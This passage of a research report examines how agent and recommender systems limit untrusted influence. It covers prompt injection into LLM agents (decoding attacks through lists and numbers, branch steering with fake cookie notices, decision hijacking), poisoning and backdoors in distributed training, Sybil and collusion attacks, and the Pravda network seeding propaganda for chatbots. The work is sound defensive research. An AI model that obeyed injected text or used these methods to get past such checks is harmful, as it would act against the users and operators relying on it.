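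The number of outcomes is different from the influence bound L, which measures how far one unit can move a result. If an agent averages ten review scores on a scale with a 10-point range, altering one review can move the mean by at most 1 point. Jacob and colleagues' agent uses the median, which can move by more than that when opinions are split.

Neither measure accounts for how much harm an outcome can do. A true-or-false answer carries only one bit, but if the question is whether to pay an invoice, that bit can determine where a large sum of money goes.

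### Long lists and large numbers

Computers store all text as numbers, so a whole number of unlimited size can carry a message of any length. A long list can also carry a message. In the calendar example, an attacker could let each time slot stand for a letter, so that a list of 100 slots spelled out a 100-character instruction. The attack would work only if the privileged model decoded the instruction and followed it, but a proof of security can't assume that it won't. Jacob and colleagues therefore limit lists to a small maximum length to prevent what they call decoding attacks. Ordinary software has to enforce this limit, because an attacker may control the quarantined model.

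Decimals need a limit on precision as well as size. A standard 64-bit decimal between 0 and 1 can take about 2^62 different values, enough to encode seven characters. Rounding it to one decimal place leaves 11 possible values. Clipping a number limits how far it can move a result, but rounding is also needed to limit how many different messages the number can carry.

The bug-fixing agent has a much wider channel than the shopping agent. Suppose a project has 2,000 files of 1,000 lines each. To describe one suspicious region, the quarantined model chooses a file, a first and last line, and one of eight roles, such as the likely source of the bug. Each description carries about 33 bits, so ten would carry about 330, or roughly 41 characters of text. The regions can also point to text that is already in the project. If an attacker had hidden instructions in a code comment, a false bug report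 could direct the privileged model to them. The tests used clean copies of each project, so they don't cover this case.

### Structured output that still contains text

Many developers ask models for output in JSON, which divides data into named fields. This doesn't restrict the channel much if some fields can contain free text. In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (March 2026), Cheng and Tsao measured what JSON formatting adds to separating the two models. OpenClaw is an open-source platform for building agents.

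They began with 22,899 malicious emails from an earlier competition. Each tried to make an email assistant send a message it shouldn't. A single agent running GPT-5-mini, with no added defences, obeyed 649 of them (2.83%). Cheng and Tsao then tried those 649 again with three defences:

| Defence | Attacks that worked, out of 649 |
|---|---|
| One agent that writes its summary in JSON | 92 (14.18%) |
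| Two agents, of which only the one that doesn't read emails can send them | 2 (0.31%) |
| Both | 0 |

Separating the agents accounted for nearly all of the reduction in successful attacks. The difference between two successes and none is too small to show that JSON added any protection. The figures may also overstate the effect of all three defences, because Cheng and Tsao chose attacks that had worked once, and some of those might have failed on a second attempt even without a defence.

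With both defences, injected content still reached 63.7% of the summaries. The JSON format had a free-text field for the body of the email, and the software that looked for suspicious phrases only recorded them, so that the researchers could measure the leak. The attacks failed because the second agent didn't act on what it read. Cheng and Tsao did not test attacks designed to survive summarising, and they acknowledge that the defence would weaken if attackers found some. Type-directed separation would have prevented any of the attackers' sentences from reaching the second agent.

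### False values and permitted actions

The designs described so far can offer two guarantees. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, call the first control flow integrity, which means untrusted data can't change which actions the plan contains or the conditions for taking them. The second, data flow security, means untrusted data can't manipulate the values those actions and conditions use. Restricting the type of data supports control flow integrity but not data flow security, because a field that accepts only numbers can still contain a false one. Jacob and colleagues place misleading data outside their threat model and list it as a limitation.

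An attacker who wants to drive a shopping agent away from a product may care little whether they use injected text or a dishonest review. In the shopping test, the injected text told the agent that the product was a banned substance, but the protected agent never saw it. A dishonest reviewer could pursue the same aim with a convincing complaint, which the quarantined model would correctly score as 0. Using the median score limits the effect of one such review when most others are favourable, but it doesn't limit the effect of fake reviews in bulk.

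Foerster and colleagues studied the problem in agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The privileged model writes a plan in advance with a branch for each situation it expects, such as closing a cookie notice if one appears. A second model looks at the screen and answers true or false, and software uses the answer to pick the branch. An attacker can design an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice, so the agent clicks on it and lands on the attacker's website while following only steps in the plan. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering.

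*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) reports that isolating an agent's planner gave almost no protection against branch steering. In 74 attacks, an ordinary agent did what the attacker wanted 90.5% of the time, and an agent with a separate, isolated planner did so 87.8% of the time.

Their own system, COBRA, limits what each branch of the agent's plan may do. Before the agent sees any web page, the planning model lists the sites, tools and values that each branch may use, and software checks every outgoing request against the list. For example, if a user asks the agent to comment on an issue on GitLab, a site for software projects, the plan allows it to read issues and post comments, so the software blocks an attempt to add an access key to the project. None of 199 attacks succeeded against COBRA, and when there was no attack,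 the agent performed 97% as well as it did without COBRA.

COBRA doesn't check whether the value that selects a branch is true. If a user authorises two outcomes and an attacker lies about which one applies, the agent may still choose the wrong one, although it can't exceed the limits on that branch. When a task depended on a fact that only an untrusted page could supply, such as a delivery address, COBRA usually asked the user for it. COBRA also can't check what free text in a permitted comment means, or detect when a compromised server responds to a normal request by doing something harmful. The planning model can also set the wrong limits. In a check of 30 cases, it wrote one set that was too strict and one that was too loose.

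A system can also rely only on a list of permitted actions, letting a single model read the untrusted text and choose from the list. *Decision Hijacking* (Wu and Lim, 2026) tested such a model, Jev, on 510 cases in which a tool's output contained an instruction to take a harmful action from the list. Jev chose that action in 1.8% of cases. When the attacker could see Jev's probabilities and revise the text up to 24 times, the figure rose to 3.5%.

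These rates are far lower than those for branch steering. The tests used different models and tasks, but one likely reason is that Wu and Lim's attacks mostly gave orders unrelated to the user's request, whereas branch steering changes the facts the agent should base its decision on. Close decisions were again the most vulnerable. The revised attacks succeeded in all 13 cases where Jev had at first preferred the safe action by a small margin or not at all, but in only 5 of the other 497.

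### Tasks that depend on the text

According to Costa and colleagues, these restrictions most hinder data-dependent tasks, where the agent can't choose its actions until it knows what the data contain. Completing today's tasks from a to-do list is an example, because the agent has to know what the list contains before it can act. A task is data-independent if the same sequence of actions completes it whatever the data contain. Forwarding a summary of an email is data-independent because the agent can pass the text along without reading it.

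Restricted types make some data-dependent tasks possible, but only if the developer can predict what the agent will need to know. Suppose a bug report explains that an online shop charges the wrong tax only when a customer changes address after paying. The quarantined model can pass on the right file and lines and the category "logic flaw", but it can't pass on the circumstances in which the error occurs. Jacob and colleagues attribute the drop in bugs fixed to this kind of information loss. Even the format they used took considerable testing to design.

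Agents that use a computer also perform worse when they have to plan everything in advance. Foerster and colleagues' plans contained about 40 branches on average, and roughly half of each plan never ran. Their system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. In Zingrillo and colleagues' tests, Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% of 361 computer tasks as an ordinary agent and 38.8% when it filled both roles in COBRA.

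A developer can recover some of these tasks by showing the text to the user, who then decides what the agent should do. But Willison expects that people who have to approve every action will soon click "OK" without reading.

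## How much honest information must a cap discard?

Caps often suppress honest information along with false information. Private training loses rare facts, and a vote among AI agents can reject the one agent that is right. A better method might avoid some of these losses, but not all. Researchers proved that some loss is unavoidable for recommender systems, which use other people's ratings to predict what a person will like. To resist fake raters, such a system must ignore some of the information from honest newcomers, and it must ignore more as the number of fake raters it has to resist grows.

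### Influence that raters earn

Resnick and Sami (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, describe a method called the Influence Limiter, which they had introduced a year earlier. It makes predictions for one person, the target, and tracks how much each rater has helped or harmed those predictions:

1. Give every rater a starting credit of c/n, where n is the number of fake accounts the system should withstand and c is the most damage they may do in total.
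2. When someone rates an item, work out how far the rating would move the prediction and how much harm that would do if the rating were misleading.
3. If the possible harm exceeds the rater's credit, shrink the move until it doesn't.
4. When the target later rates the item, compare the prediction's error before and after the rater's move. Add any improvement to the rater's credit and subtract any harm.

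A rater can never lose more credit than it has, so the harm it does can exceed the good it does by at most c/n. In total, n fake accounts can do net harm of at most n × c/n, or c. Resnick and Sami call a system (n, c)-robust if an attacker with up to n fake identities can't cause more than c of immediate damage, summed over all items. Their proof makes mild technical assumptions about the attack but none about how many raters are honest.

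Suppose a system predicts the chance that the target will like a film. It measures error as the squared difference between that chance and the outcome, which is 1 if the target likes the film and 0 if not. With c = 1 and n = 100, a newcomer starts with a credit of 0.01. The prediction is 0.5, and without a cap the newcomer's rating would raise it to 0.9. If the target then disliked the film, the error would be 0.81 instead of 0.25. The possible harm, 0.56, far exceeds the newcomer's credit, so the system raises the prediction only to about 0.51.

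If the target likes the film, the newcomer's credit rises to about 0.02. At first, the credit almost doubles with each correct rating. After seven correct ratings it exceeds 0.56, so the eighth counts in full. In this simplified version, one early mistake would use up all the credit, so a practical system would risk only part of it at a time.

A clipped mean lets raters gain by exaggerating. The Influence Limiter instead gives credit only for accurate predictions, so raters who want more influence do best by rating honestly. Someone who repeats earlier ratings earns little credit, because those ratings have already moved the prediction.

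### Informed newcomers and random guessers

While honest raters build up credit, the system ignores part of what they know. Resnick and Sami proved that the Influence Limiter discards at most on the order of log(n/c) information from each honest rater, in total across all their ratings. They also proved that, in the worst case, any (n, c)-robust system must discard at least that much, up to a constant factor.

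The table uses c = 1 and natural logarithms. Its last two columns continue the film example, with a rater who is always right.

| Fake accounts to withstand (n) | Starting credit (c/n) | log(n/c) | Correct ratings needed for full influence | Random guessers, out of n, expected to have a perfect record by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 4.6 | 7 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 9.2 | 14 | 0.6 |
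| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 13.8 | 21 | 0.5 |

Going from 100 fake accounts to 10,000 cuts the starting credit to a hundredth but only doubles the information term.

The last column shows why no robust method can avoid this loss. In their proof, Resnick and Sami consider attackers who rate at random. Of 100 people guessing whether the target will like each film, about 50 will be right about the first film and 25 about the first two. After seven films, probably at most one will have a perfect record. Until then, the system can't distinguish an informed newcomer from a lucky guesser, so it has to limit both.

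This loss matters little for someone who rates hundreds of films, but an occasional rater may never reach full influence. Tournesol's users, for example, had made about 19 comparisons on average, fewer than the 21 correct ratings in the last row.

Because log(n/c) grows without limit as n does, a system that had to withstand any number of fake accounts would have to discard all the information honest raters provide, making it useless.

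The guarantee is also limited to a rating's immediate effect on the prediction. An attacker who knows how the system works may be able to choose ratings that distort its later predictions. Resnick and Sami leave this problem open.

### Christiano's reputation protocol

The Influence Limiter requires the same rater to advise the same target many times. In a large online marketplace, a buyer may never hear from the same reviewer twice. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) presents a protocol for this situation.

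The protocol covers N users over T rounds. In each round, either two users can interact or one user can use a resource, such as a merchant or a film. Refusing yields a payoff of 0, and accepting yields one between −ρ and ρ. The goal is for honest users to do almost as well as if they had known from the start who was honest and dealt only with one another.

Feedback can be very unreliable. Suppose Alice says she did Bob a favour, but Bob reports no benefit. Other users can't tell whether the favour failed by chance, Alice only pretended to do it, or Bob is lying.

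For each pair of users, the protocol keeps a probability P that they should interact, which starts at 1. After each round, a learning algorithm uses the reported payoffs to choose two numbers for the pair, J for joining them and C for separating them. The new probability is

(1 − J − C) × P + J.

With P = 1, J = 0.05 and C = 0.2, the probability falls to 0.8. J never reaches zero, so the protocol still occasionally tests pairs it has learned to keep apart.

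Under Christiano's protocol, the honest users' total payoff falls short of the ideal by at most on the order of ρ∛(NT²). No protocol can guarantee a shortfall below the order of ρ√(NT). Each additional dishonest user reduces the honest users' total payoff by at most about ρk^(2/3) under Christiano's protocol, and by at least about ρk^(1/2) in the worst case under any protocol, where k = T/N is the number of rounds per user.

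With ρ = 1 and constants ignored, these amounts are 100 and 32 after 1,000 rounds per user. After a million rounds, they are 10,000 and 1,000. Both keep growing, but more slowly than the number of rounds.

The square root in the lower bound comes from chance. If 100 interactions each score +1 or −1 at random, the total will typically be about 10 away from zero. A dishonest user can therefore do about that much damage before the losses stand out from bad luck.

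The loss per dishonest user grows with k, whereas the Influence Limiter caps the loss per fake account at c/n. Christiano accepts the weaker bound to cover cases where users rarely get advice from the same source twice. The protocol is also far from practical. Christiano suggests that, with plausible numbers, the current bound could require tens of thousands of interactions per user, and that a tighter bound might reduce this to hundreds.

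Christiano (2017) emphasises in a later thesis, *Manipulation-resistant Online Learning*, that the loss depends on the number of malicious users, not on how much data they supply. A single account that submits 5,000 reviews therefore gains no extra allowance.

The thesis also describes a case where users gain little from sharing information instead of learning separately, because the algorithm can't determine whose reports to trust. Suppose each user chooses among 200 merchants and learns only how the chosen one performed. Christiano proves that, in the worst case, any algorithm does much worse than always choosing the best merchant throughout each user's first 100 purchases.

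### Fixed and earned caps

A fixed cap gives every source the same limit, regardless of its record. The regularised median, for example, delays every correction by the same number of raters, even if they have all been right many times before. An earned cap starts lower but rises for sources that prove accurate, so it eventually stops discarding their information.

Earned caps need later feedback on who was right, and attackers must not control that feedback. The Influence Limiter gets it from the target's own ratings. Groups of AI agents can get it by running the code they write or waiting for the outcomes they forecast. But a rater's view on a moral question or a web page's claim about an obscure event may never be clearly confirmed or refuted.

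*Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for AI agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, relies on reviews by other agents instead. New agents start with a minimum weight and gain more when their contributions pass review. This rewards accuracy only if the reviewers can recognise it. Enough fake newcomers can also outweigh the established agents because, unlike the Influence Limiter's starting credit, the minimum weight is not divided by the number of fakes expected.

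An earned cap can also allow a large error in a single decision. A rater who has earned a credit of 0.6 by rating films accurately could use all of it to promote one bad product. The rater's net harm over all items would still be within the limit, but the people who bought the product would still be harmed. If a decision can't be undone, a developer could add a fixed limit on how far any source can move it, however much credit the source has.

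### One source that is right before the others

Suppose one source correctly reports that a drug has a dangerous side effect before anyone else. A fixed cap gives this report the same small weight as any other. Under the Influence Limiter, a source with a strong record can change the prediction substantially, but a newcomer with a credit of 0.01 can move it only from 0.50 to about 0.51. Resnick and Sami's lower bound suggests that no robust method can do much better for the newcomer from ratings alone, so the system would need other evidence, such as patient records.

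The same problem arises when several AI models produce an answer together. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) argue that a system may have to discard an answer that only one model supports, even if it seems better, because "a lone 'genius' model could also be the malicious one".

Their method, consensus sampling, assumes that at least s of k models are safe, without knowing which ones:

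1. Pick a model at random and have it generate an answer.
2. Calculate how likely each of the k models was to produce that answer.
3. Divide the average of the s lowest probabilities by the average of all k, and accept the answer with that probability.
4. If the system rejects the answer, try again. After R rejections, give no answer.

Suppose there are three models and s = 2. If the models would produce an answer with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the system accepts it 75% of the time. If one model would produce it with a probability of 0.6 and the other two with a probability of 0.001 each, the system accepts it only about 0.5% of the time, whether the first model is highly capable or malicious.

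The system makes up to R attempts to produce an answer, and the chance of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average for the s safest models. A larger R therefore weakens the guarantee but makes the system more likely to answer. If each attempt has a 20% chance of being accepted, the system gives no answer 11% of the time with R = 10 and 1% of the time with R = 20. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may agree very little on exact wording, which would make the system fail to answer more often.

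*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a version that always answers, choosing one of the rejected candidates if every attempt fails. Its safety proof treats the chance of that failure as negligible, but with the same 20% acceptance rate and ten attempts, every attempt would fail 11% of the time.

### Letting one source stop an action but not start it

Setting s = 1 in consensus sampling gives every model a veto, because the system never accepts an answer that any model assigns zero probability. One safe model is then enough for the safety guarantee, but one malicious model can stop the system from answering at all.

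A one-sided rule like this gives a lone correct source some influence without letting a lone attacker choose the result. The disagreement between the regulator's corrected drug dose and the nine outdated pages would stop the system from recommending either dose, and it could refer the user to a pharmacist.

Boeing adopted a rule of this kind for the 737 MAX after two fatal crashes. The aircraft's MCAS software, which automatically pushed the nose down in certain conditions, relied on one sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A single false reading could make the software push the nose down repeatedly, so the US aviation regulator, the FAA, ordered changes.

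The new software compares readings from two sensors. If they differ by 5.5 degrees or more for a set time, it disables the system that includes MCAS, as Aviation Today (2020) reported. One faulty sensor can therefore stop the automatic action but can't trigger it alone. According to Boeing's *737 Updates*, MCAS also activates only once and never pushes harder than the pilot can counteract with the control column. This limits the damage if both sensors are wrong in the same way.

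The rule works because the aircraft can fly safely without MCAS. It would be a poor choice for a fire alarm, because one faulty or hostile sensor could prevent a warning. Letting any one sensor start the alarm is safer.

Vetoes also become less practical as the number of sources grows. If 100 honest sources each independently raise a false alarm 1% of the time, at least one will do so in 63% of decisions. Requiring three objections reduces this to 8%, but then a lone source that is right can no longer stop the action.

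## How do coordinated sources get past caps?

A cap limits the influence of one unit, such as an account or a website, so coordinated sources can get past it by using several units together. One person may run all of them, or real people with separate accounts may agree on a plan. Colluders may keep each contribution small enough to pass as honest, and one publisher may put the same material on dozens of websites. In each case, the cap can limit every unit exactly as proved, but their combined influence can still change the result.

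### One person with many identities

Douceur proved in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, one participant in an open network can always pose as several, except under conditions that no large network meets. Everyone would need nearly the same resources, and everyone would have to check all identities at the same moment. If existing participants vouch for newcomers, each newcomer would also need the support of more participants than there are dishonest ones.

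The proof shows what happens when each condition fails:

- If newcomers must solve a computational puzzle, an attacker with 1,000 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as 1,000 participants.
- If the checks take place one after another, the attacker can use the same computer to pass each of them, so there is no limit on the number of identities.
- If three vouchers are enough, three dishonest participants can admit as many fakes as they like.
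- If 10,000 honest participants run their checks at different times and five vouchers are enough, even an attacker with minimal resources can obtain 2,000 identities.

Douceur also calculated that if each dishonest participant can present g identities, a system that tolerates a share φ of dishonest identities tolerates only a share φ/g of dishonest participants. For example, a system that can tolerate one third of its identities being dishonest can tolerate only one participant in 30 being dishonest if each dishonest participant presents ten identities.

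The authority can be indirect. A system that counts internet addresses relies on the organisations that allocate them, and Tournesol relies on employers when it trusts certain email domains. Douceur warns that designers may not notice such reliance. His example is a storage system that identified computers by their internet addresses, a method that a proposed privacy feature would have undermined. An authority must also ensure that nobody gets two identities, and *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gives no method for this.

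### Steady harm and sudden failure

How much an attacker gains from extra identities depends on the rule that combines their scores. Suppose 101 accounts score an item from 0 to 10. Each colluder runs ten accounts, all of which give it 10, and the honest accounts all give it 0.

| Dishonest people | Colluding accounts (F) | Mean after clipping to 0–10 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.0 | 0 |
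| 3 | 30 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 6 | 60 | 5.9 | 10 |

The clipped mean is additive, so each colluding account moves it by about 0.1, starting with the first. The median behaves like a majority vote, so 50 colluding accounts have no effect, but 51 determine the result. Going from five dishonest people to six changes the median from much better than the clipped mean to much worse.

The median also hides collusion from an operator who looks only at the result. It is 0 with fifty colluding accounts, the same as with none, whereas a clipped mean would already have drifted to 5. To notice the collusion, the operator would have to watch the margin of the vote as well.

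Disagreement among honest accounts lowers the threshold for moving the median. If 30 honest accounts give the item 10, only 21 colluding accounts are needed to move the median to 10. The same 21 can move the clipped mean by at most 2.1, whatever scores the honest accounts give. Allouah and colleagues' regularised median combines the two patterns, with a threshold followed by a steady rise.

### Hiding in honest variation

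Colluders can also avoid triggering a cap at all. Honest contributions vary, and a cap that didn't allow for this would discard a lot of honest information. Colluders who all skew their contributions in the same direction but stay within the allowed range look like ordinary participants.

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes this kind of attack on distributed training, in which many machines each compute a gradient from their own data and a server combines the gradients at every step. The corrupt machines send small, coordinated changes. These got past the defences of the time, which discarded or outvoted gradients far from the rest because defenders had assumed that an attacker would send extreme ones. With 20% of the machines corrupt, the attack cut an image classifier's accuracy by 50%. It could also plant backdoors without reducing accuracy.

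In a simplified example, 100 machines each send one number per round. The 80 honest ones vary randomly around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the 20 colluders all send 1. In a typical round, about 13 honest machines send something higher, so the colluders don't stand out, and clipping at 2 doesn't change their values. They shift the mean by 0.2 and the median by about 0.32. The median shifts more because all 20 colluders are on the same side of it.

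A shift of 0.2 is small, but the colluders push in the same direction every round. Over 100 rounds, the honest machines' random variation mostly cancels out, leaving the running total about 0.9 from where it should be, while the colluders' shifts add up to 20. The influence bound holds in every round, but it doesn't limit the total.

Later defences therefore use information from more than one round. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, showed that rules that use each round in isolation can fail against such attacks, and that having each machine send a running average of its gradients helps. If the average keeps nine tenths of its previous value each round, the random part of the variation between honest machines shrinks to about 23% of its original size, so colluders must stay much closer to the honest gradients to go unnoticed. Averaging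 doesn't shrink lasting differences between honest sources. A hospital that treats mostly children will send different gradients from one that treats mostly adults in every round, and colluders can pass off their changes as this kind of difference throughout training. The email senders whom Chua and colleagues studied differed by about as much as the clipping limit.

Ratings also have a natural range, but a false rating within it can affect later ratings by changing which items honest users try. Fujisaki and Yang (2026), in *Hijacking online reviews*, simulated a site with 50 items where users tend to try whatever currently has a high average. One malicious reviewer submitted two ratings on the normal one-to-five-star scale, a high one for the worst item and a low one for the best. This did more harm than a campaign against many items, because the changed averages drew honest users towards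 the worst item and away from the best. The damage was greatest when items had few earlier reviews. Clipping ratings to the scale would have changed nothing, since both were already on it. The F times L rule covers only the direct effect of the two ratings, not the change in what honest users went on to review.

### When real users organise

Identity checks don't help when each coordinated account belongs to a different person. The clearest evidence comes from a recommender system with a proven limit on unwanted content.

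In *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025) designed a system for video platforms that have a button for rejecting recommendations. The system predicts how likely each user is to reject each video and removes videos whose likelihood is above a threshold. It sets the threshold from past feedback so that the average share of rejected videos stays below a chosen limit, α. It replaces the removed videos with ones the user has already watched without complaint. Honest feedback is sparse. Even among the 7,601 users in their data who had rejected something, more than 95% rejected less than 1% of what they saw.

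A year later, De Toni, Consonni and colleagues (2026), in *With a Little Help From My Friends*, asked what would happen if a few users coordinated their rejections. They proved that K colluders among Q users lower the limit for everyone else from α to

α − K/(Q + 1) × r,

where r is the average share of recommended videos that the colluders reject. The limit can't fall below zero. The proven guarantee therefore becomes stricter under attack, and honest users see even less unwanted content.

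Colluding users can make recommendations worse for everyone else. Suppose a system has 4,000 users and must keep the average share of recommendations they reject at or below a limit, α, of 0.1%. If 40 colluders each reject a tenth of what the system recommends to them, they alone add 0.1 percentage points to the average, which uses up the whole limit. The system then has to keep removing videos, including ones that nearly everybody else would like.

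In tests on data from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, about 40 colluders, or 1% of users, rejected no more than 1% of the videos they saw. This lowered a standard measure of ranking quality for other users by up to 20%. When the colluders rejected 10%, up to 80% of the recommended videos were ones the user had already seen.

These worst cases assume that the group knows the platform's hidden risk scores. When about eight colluders rejected 10% of videos, ranking quality fell by roughly 10% if they knew the scores and 2% if they had only public like counts. Without the scores, groups that rejected less than 1% of videos had no appreciable effect. Colluders also couldn't suppress one chosen category of video, because the threshold depends on how many videos people reject, not which ones.

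The attack was possible because honest users gave so little feedback. When most people give almost none, a few who give a moderate amount supply much of the signal. Similarly, the triggers in Souly and colleagues' experiments were invented, so no honest documents competed with the attacker's.

Coordinated sources can also promote something. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) examined whether fans could help a little-known artist by each adding the same song to an existing playlist. They took a model that the streaming service Deezer had used, trained it on about a million Spotify playlists, and compared how often it recommended the song with the share of playlists that contained it. A ratio of 1 would mean proportional influence.

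| Share of playlists in the group | Ratio when each fan adds the song at a random position | Ratio when the fans coordinate its position |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% (about 200 playlists) | 0 | 22.8 |
| 0.1% (about 1,000) | 3.4 | 16.4 |
| 0.2% (about 2,000) | 4.3 | 10.7 |

As few as 60 playlists could achieve a ratio of up to 25. Every fan made the smallest possible edit, so a cap on changes per playlist would have allowed every edit. The gain came from the model recommending only the highest-scoring songs for each playlist, which means small edits can lift a song past the cut-off only when they are concentrated.

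It is not clear that anyone should stop the fans. This model gave 80% of its recommendations to 10% of the artists. The campaign barely reduced the quality of recommendations, and the songs it displaced came from artists of all levels of popularity. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) similarly finds conditions under which users who deliberately give high ratings to a minority's favourite improve recommendations for that minority, with very little loss of overall accuracy. But Baumann and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that an already famous artist, or one person with many playlists, could use the same method. The data would look the same. A cap that blocked this method would block fans as well as fraud, and telling them apart requires knowing who is behind the playlists and what they want.

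### One network, 88 websites

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that copy almost all their content in bulk from Russian state media, Telegram channels and official sites. CheckFirst's *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026) counts 15 million articles since June 2023, on 88 websites in 47 languages. France's agency against foreign digital interference linked the network to TigerWeb, a company in occupied Crimea. The EU sanctioned TigerWeb in July 2025.

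A cap per website would treat this one operation as 88 sources. For example, if a developer randomly assigned websites to 50 separately trained models, the operation would reach about 42 of the models.

The Pravda network's text also reaches people and AI systems through other sites. CheckFirst found more than 1,900 links to the network in Wikipedia. According to CheckFirst, the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) traced about 40,000 of the network's English articles into Common Crawl, a web archive that many developers use for training. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) concludes that the network is almost certainly meant to shape what language models answer. But developers filter the archive before training, so an article's presence there doesn't prove that any model learned from it.

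But filters may miss this kind of material. When Graf and colleagues simulated one actor's comments on many unrelated pages, a filter for duplicate documents did not change how many of the comments survived. About two thirds of the planted claims also survived rewriting by a model, a step developers sometimes use to produce training data.

Researchers disagree about how much the network has achieved. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network. The Decoder reported that 33.5% of the answers repeated the false claim, 48.2% identified it as disinformation and 18.2% were inconclusive. NewsGuard attributed the repetition of false claims to deliberate flooding of the web.

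*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) attributes such answers mainly to data voids, which are topics that reliable sources barely cover. The researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots in April 2025 and got 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited the network. Nearly all of the 34 citations came in reply to narrow questions that closely matched the network's own stories. The researchers argue that if flooding had worked, the chatbots should have cited the network in reply to all kinds of questions. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions and for using obscure ones.

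Their own evidence is limited to thirteen questions on one day, and almost all the citations came from one chatbot, Microsoft's Copilot. Citations are also a better measure of what a chatbot finds in a search than of what it learned in training.

Tests from 2026 fit the data-void explanation reasonably well. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that popular chatbots did surprisingly well on 30 questions NPR and NewsGuard based on recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. Some of the AI summaries above search results were less reliable. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) instead tested topics that the mainstream press had not covered. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral Large in 71%. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of those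 cases and Mistral in 48%. The two studies used different questions, models and scoring, so their results are only roughly comparable.

An attacker can benefit from a void with fewer than 88 websites. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) describes a study of claims from a single fake human rights organisation. Across five models, 16.6% of answers treated the claims in a way that could serve propaganda, although at least one of the models had since been retired.

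The two explanations also overlap, because anyone who invents an event creates a data void. GDI asked whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. It hadn't, so no mainstream outlet had reported a capture, and the available reports all came from one side. When a network publishes such a claim on many sites, several sources appear to agree. A system that counts pages or sites then counts the false reports and has no accurate ones to offset them.

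Blocking known sites may not be enough, because the same claims appear elsewhere. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. Those sites turned up in the searches for 30 of 34 answers without the list, and for one answer with it. Claude agreed with the false claim about equally often, in 10 answers in one condition and 13 in the other, though the sample is too small to rule out a modest effect.

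### What AI does to the price of a participant

Fake participation was already cheap before language models. Earlier research cited by De Toni and colleagues found that an operator could pay between $0.80 and $3.00 to have 100 real people engage with a social media profile. Clicks and likes take little skill, but someone had to write reviews, comments and conversations, which limited how many believable people one operator could pose as. Someone who spends ten minutes on each review can write 48 in an eight-hour day. A language model can write thousands, each worded differently, including in languages the operator doesn't speak.

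Operators have recently used AI in this way. A Ukrainian news site reported in *OpenAI выявила российскую ботоферму, использовавшую ChatGPT* ("OpenAI uncovered a Russian bot farm that used ChatGPT") that OpenAI had blocked a group of accounts, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write comments and posts in English and German with no sign of their origin. The group also generated logos and profiles for dozens of Telegram channels. In March 2026, DFRLab described a coordinated network of YouTube channels with synthetic presenters and AI-written scripts, which had drawn nearly two billion views. *This Week In Disinformation 19*, from the newsletter The Disinformation Observer (2026), reported that at least 325 AI-generated accounts, whose creators had not been identified, were posting coordinated political content on four platforms.

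None of these cases measures how far costs have fallen, and cheaper writing doesn't always mean more of it. The Pravda network has used AI tools, but it published about 18,000 articles a day in the autumn of 2026, close to its 2025 average. Operators still need accounts, too. The same newsletter describes a man in the Ukrainian city of Zhytomyr who sold 3,000 fake Telegram accounts a month from his flat.

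AI matters more where a platform treats human effort as evidence of a separate person. Douceur's resource tests work only if one participant can't do the work of many, and with AI one participant can now write many plausible reviews or keep up many conversations. A recommender that relied on such effort now has to plan for more fakes, and under Resnick and Sami's bound it may have to discard more of each honest newcomer's information.

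## Can a system cap coordinated groups instead of single accounts?

A system can cap a group's combined influence by tying influence to something that extra accounts don't multiply, such as money spent, trust from outsiders or approval from people who usually disagree. Some of these methods provably limit an attacker's influence no matter how many fake accounts the attacker opens. But none can reliably distinguish a group that colludes from one that agrees because it is right, so they also limit the influence of honest groups.

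### Making extra votes cost more than they gain

Voting theorists call a rule false-name-proof if nobody ever gains by voting under extra names. This is stricter than strategyproofness. A majority vote between two options is strategyproof, because you never help your favourite by voting against it, but the rule isn't false-name-proof, because you can help your favourite by voting again from a second account.

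A voting rule is false-name-proof if no one can gain by voting from extra accounts. When extra accounts are free, the best such rule for two options picks an option only if every vote is for it, and otherwise flips a coin (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008, *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*). An option that leads by 100 votes to 1 therefore wins only half the time.

A cost for extra votes improves this a great deal. Let winning be worth 1 to each voter, and let each vote after the first cost c on the same scale. If option A has a votes and option B has b, with a at least as large as b and both above zero, the best rule picks A with probability

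1/2 + c(a − b), up to a maximum of 1.

An extra vote raises its option's chance of winning by at most c, which is what the vote costs, so nobody profits from buying one. With c = 0.15, A wins 65% of the time when it leads 3–2 and 95% when it leads 5–2. Close results become rarer as more people vote, so in large elections this rule almost always picks the majority's choice. *False-name-proof voting with costs over two alternatives* (2014), by the same researchers, extends the analysis to other patterns of cost.

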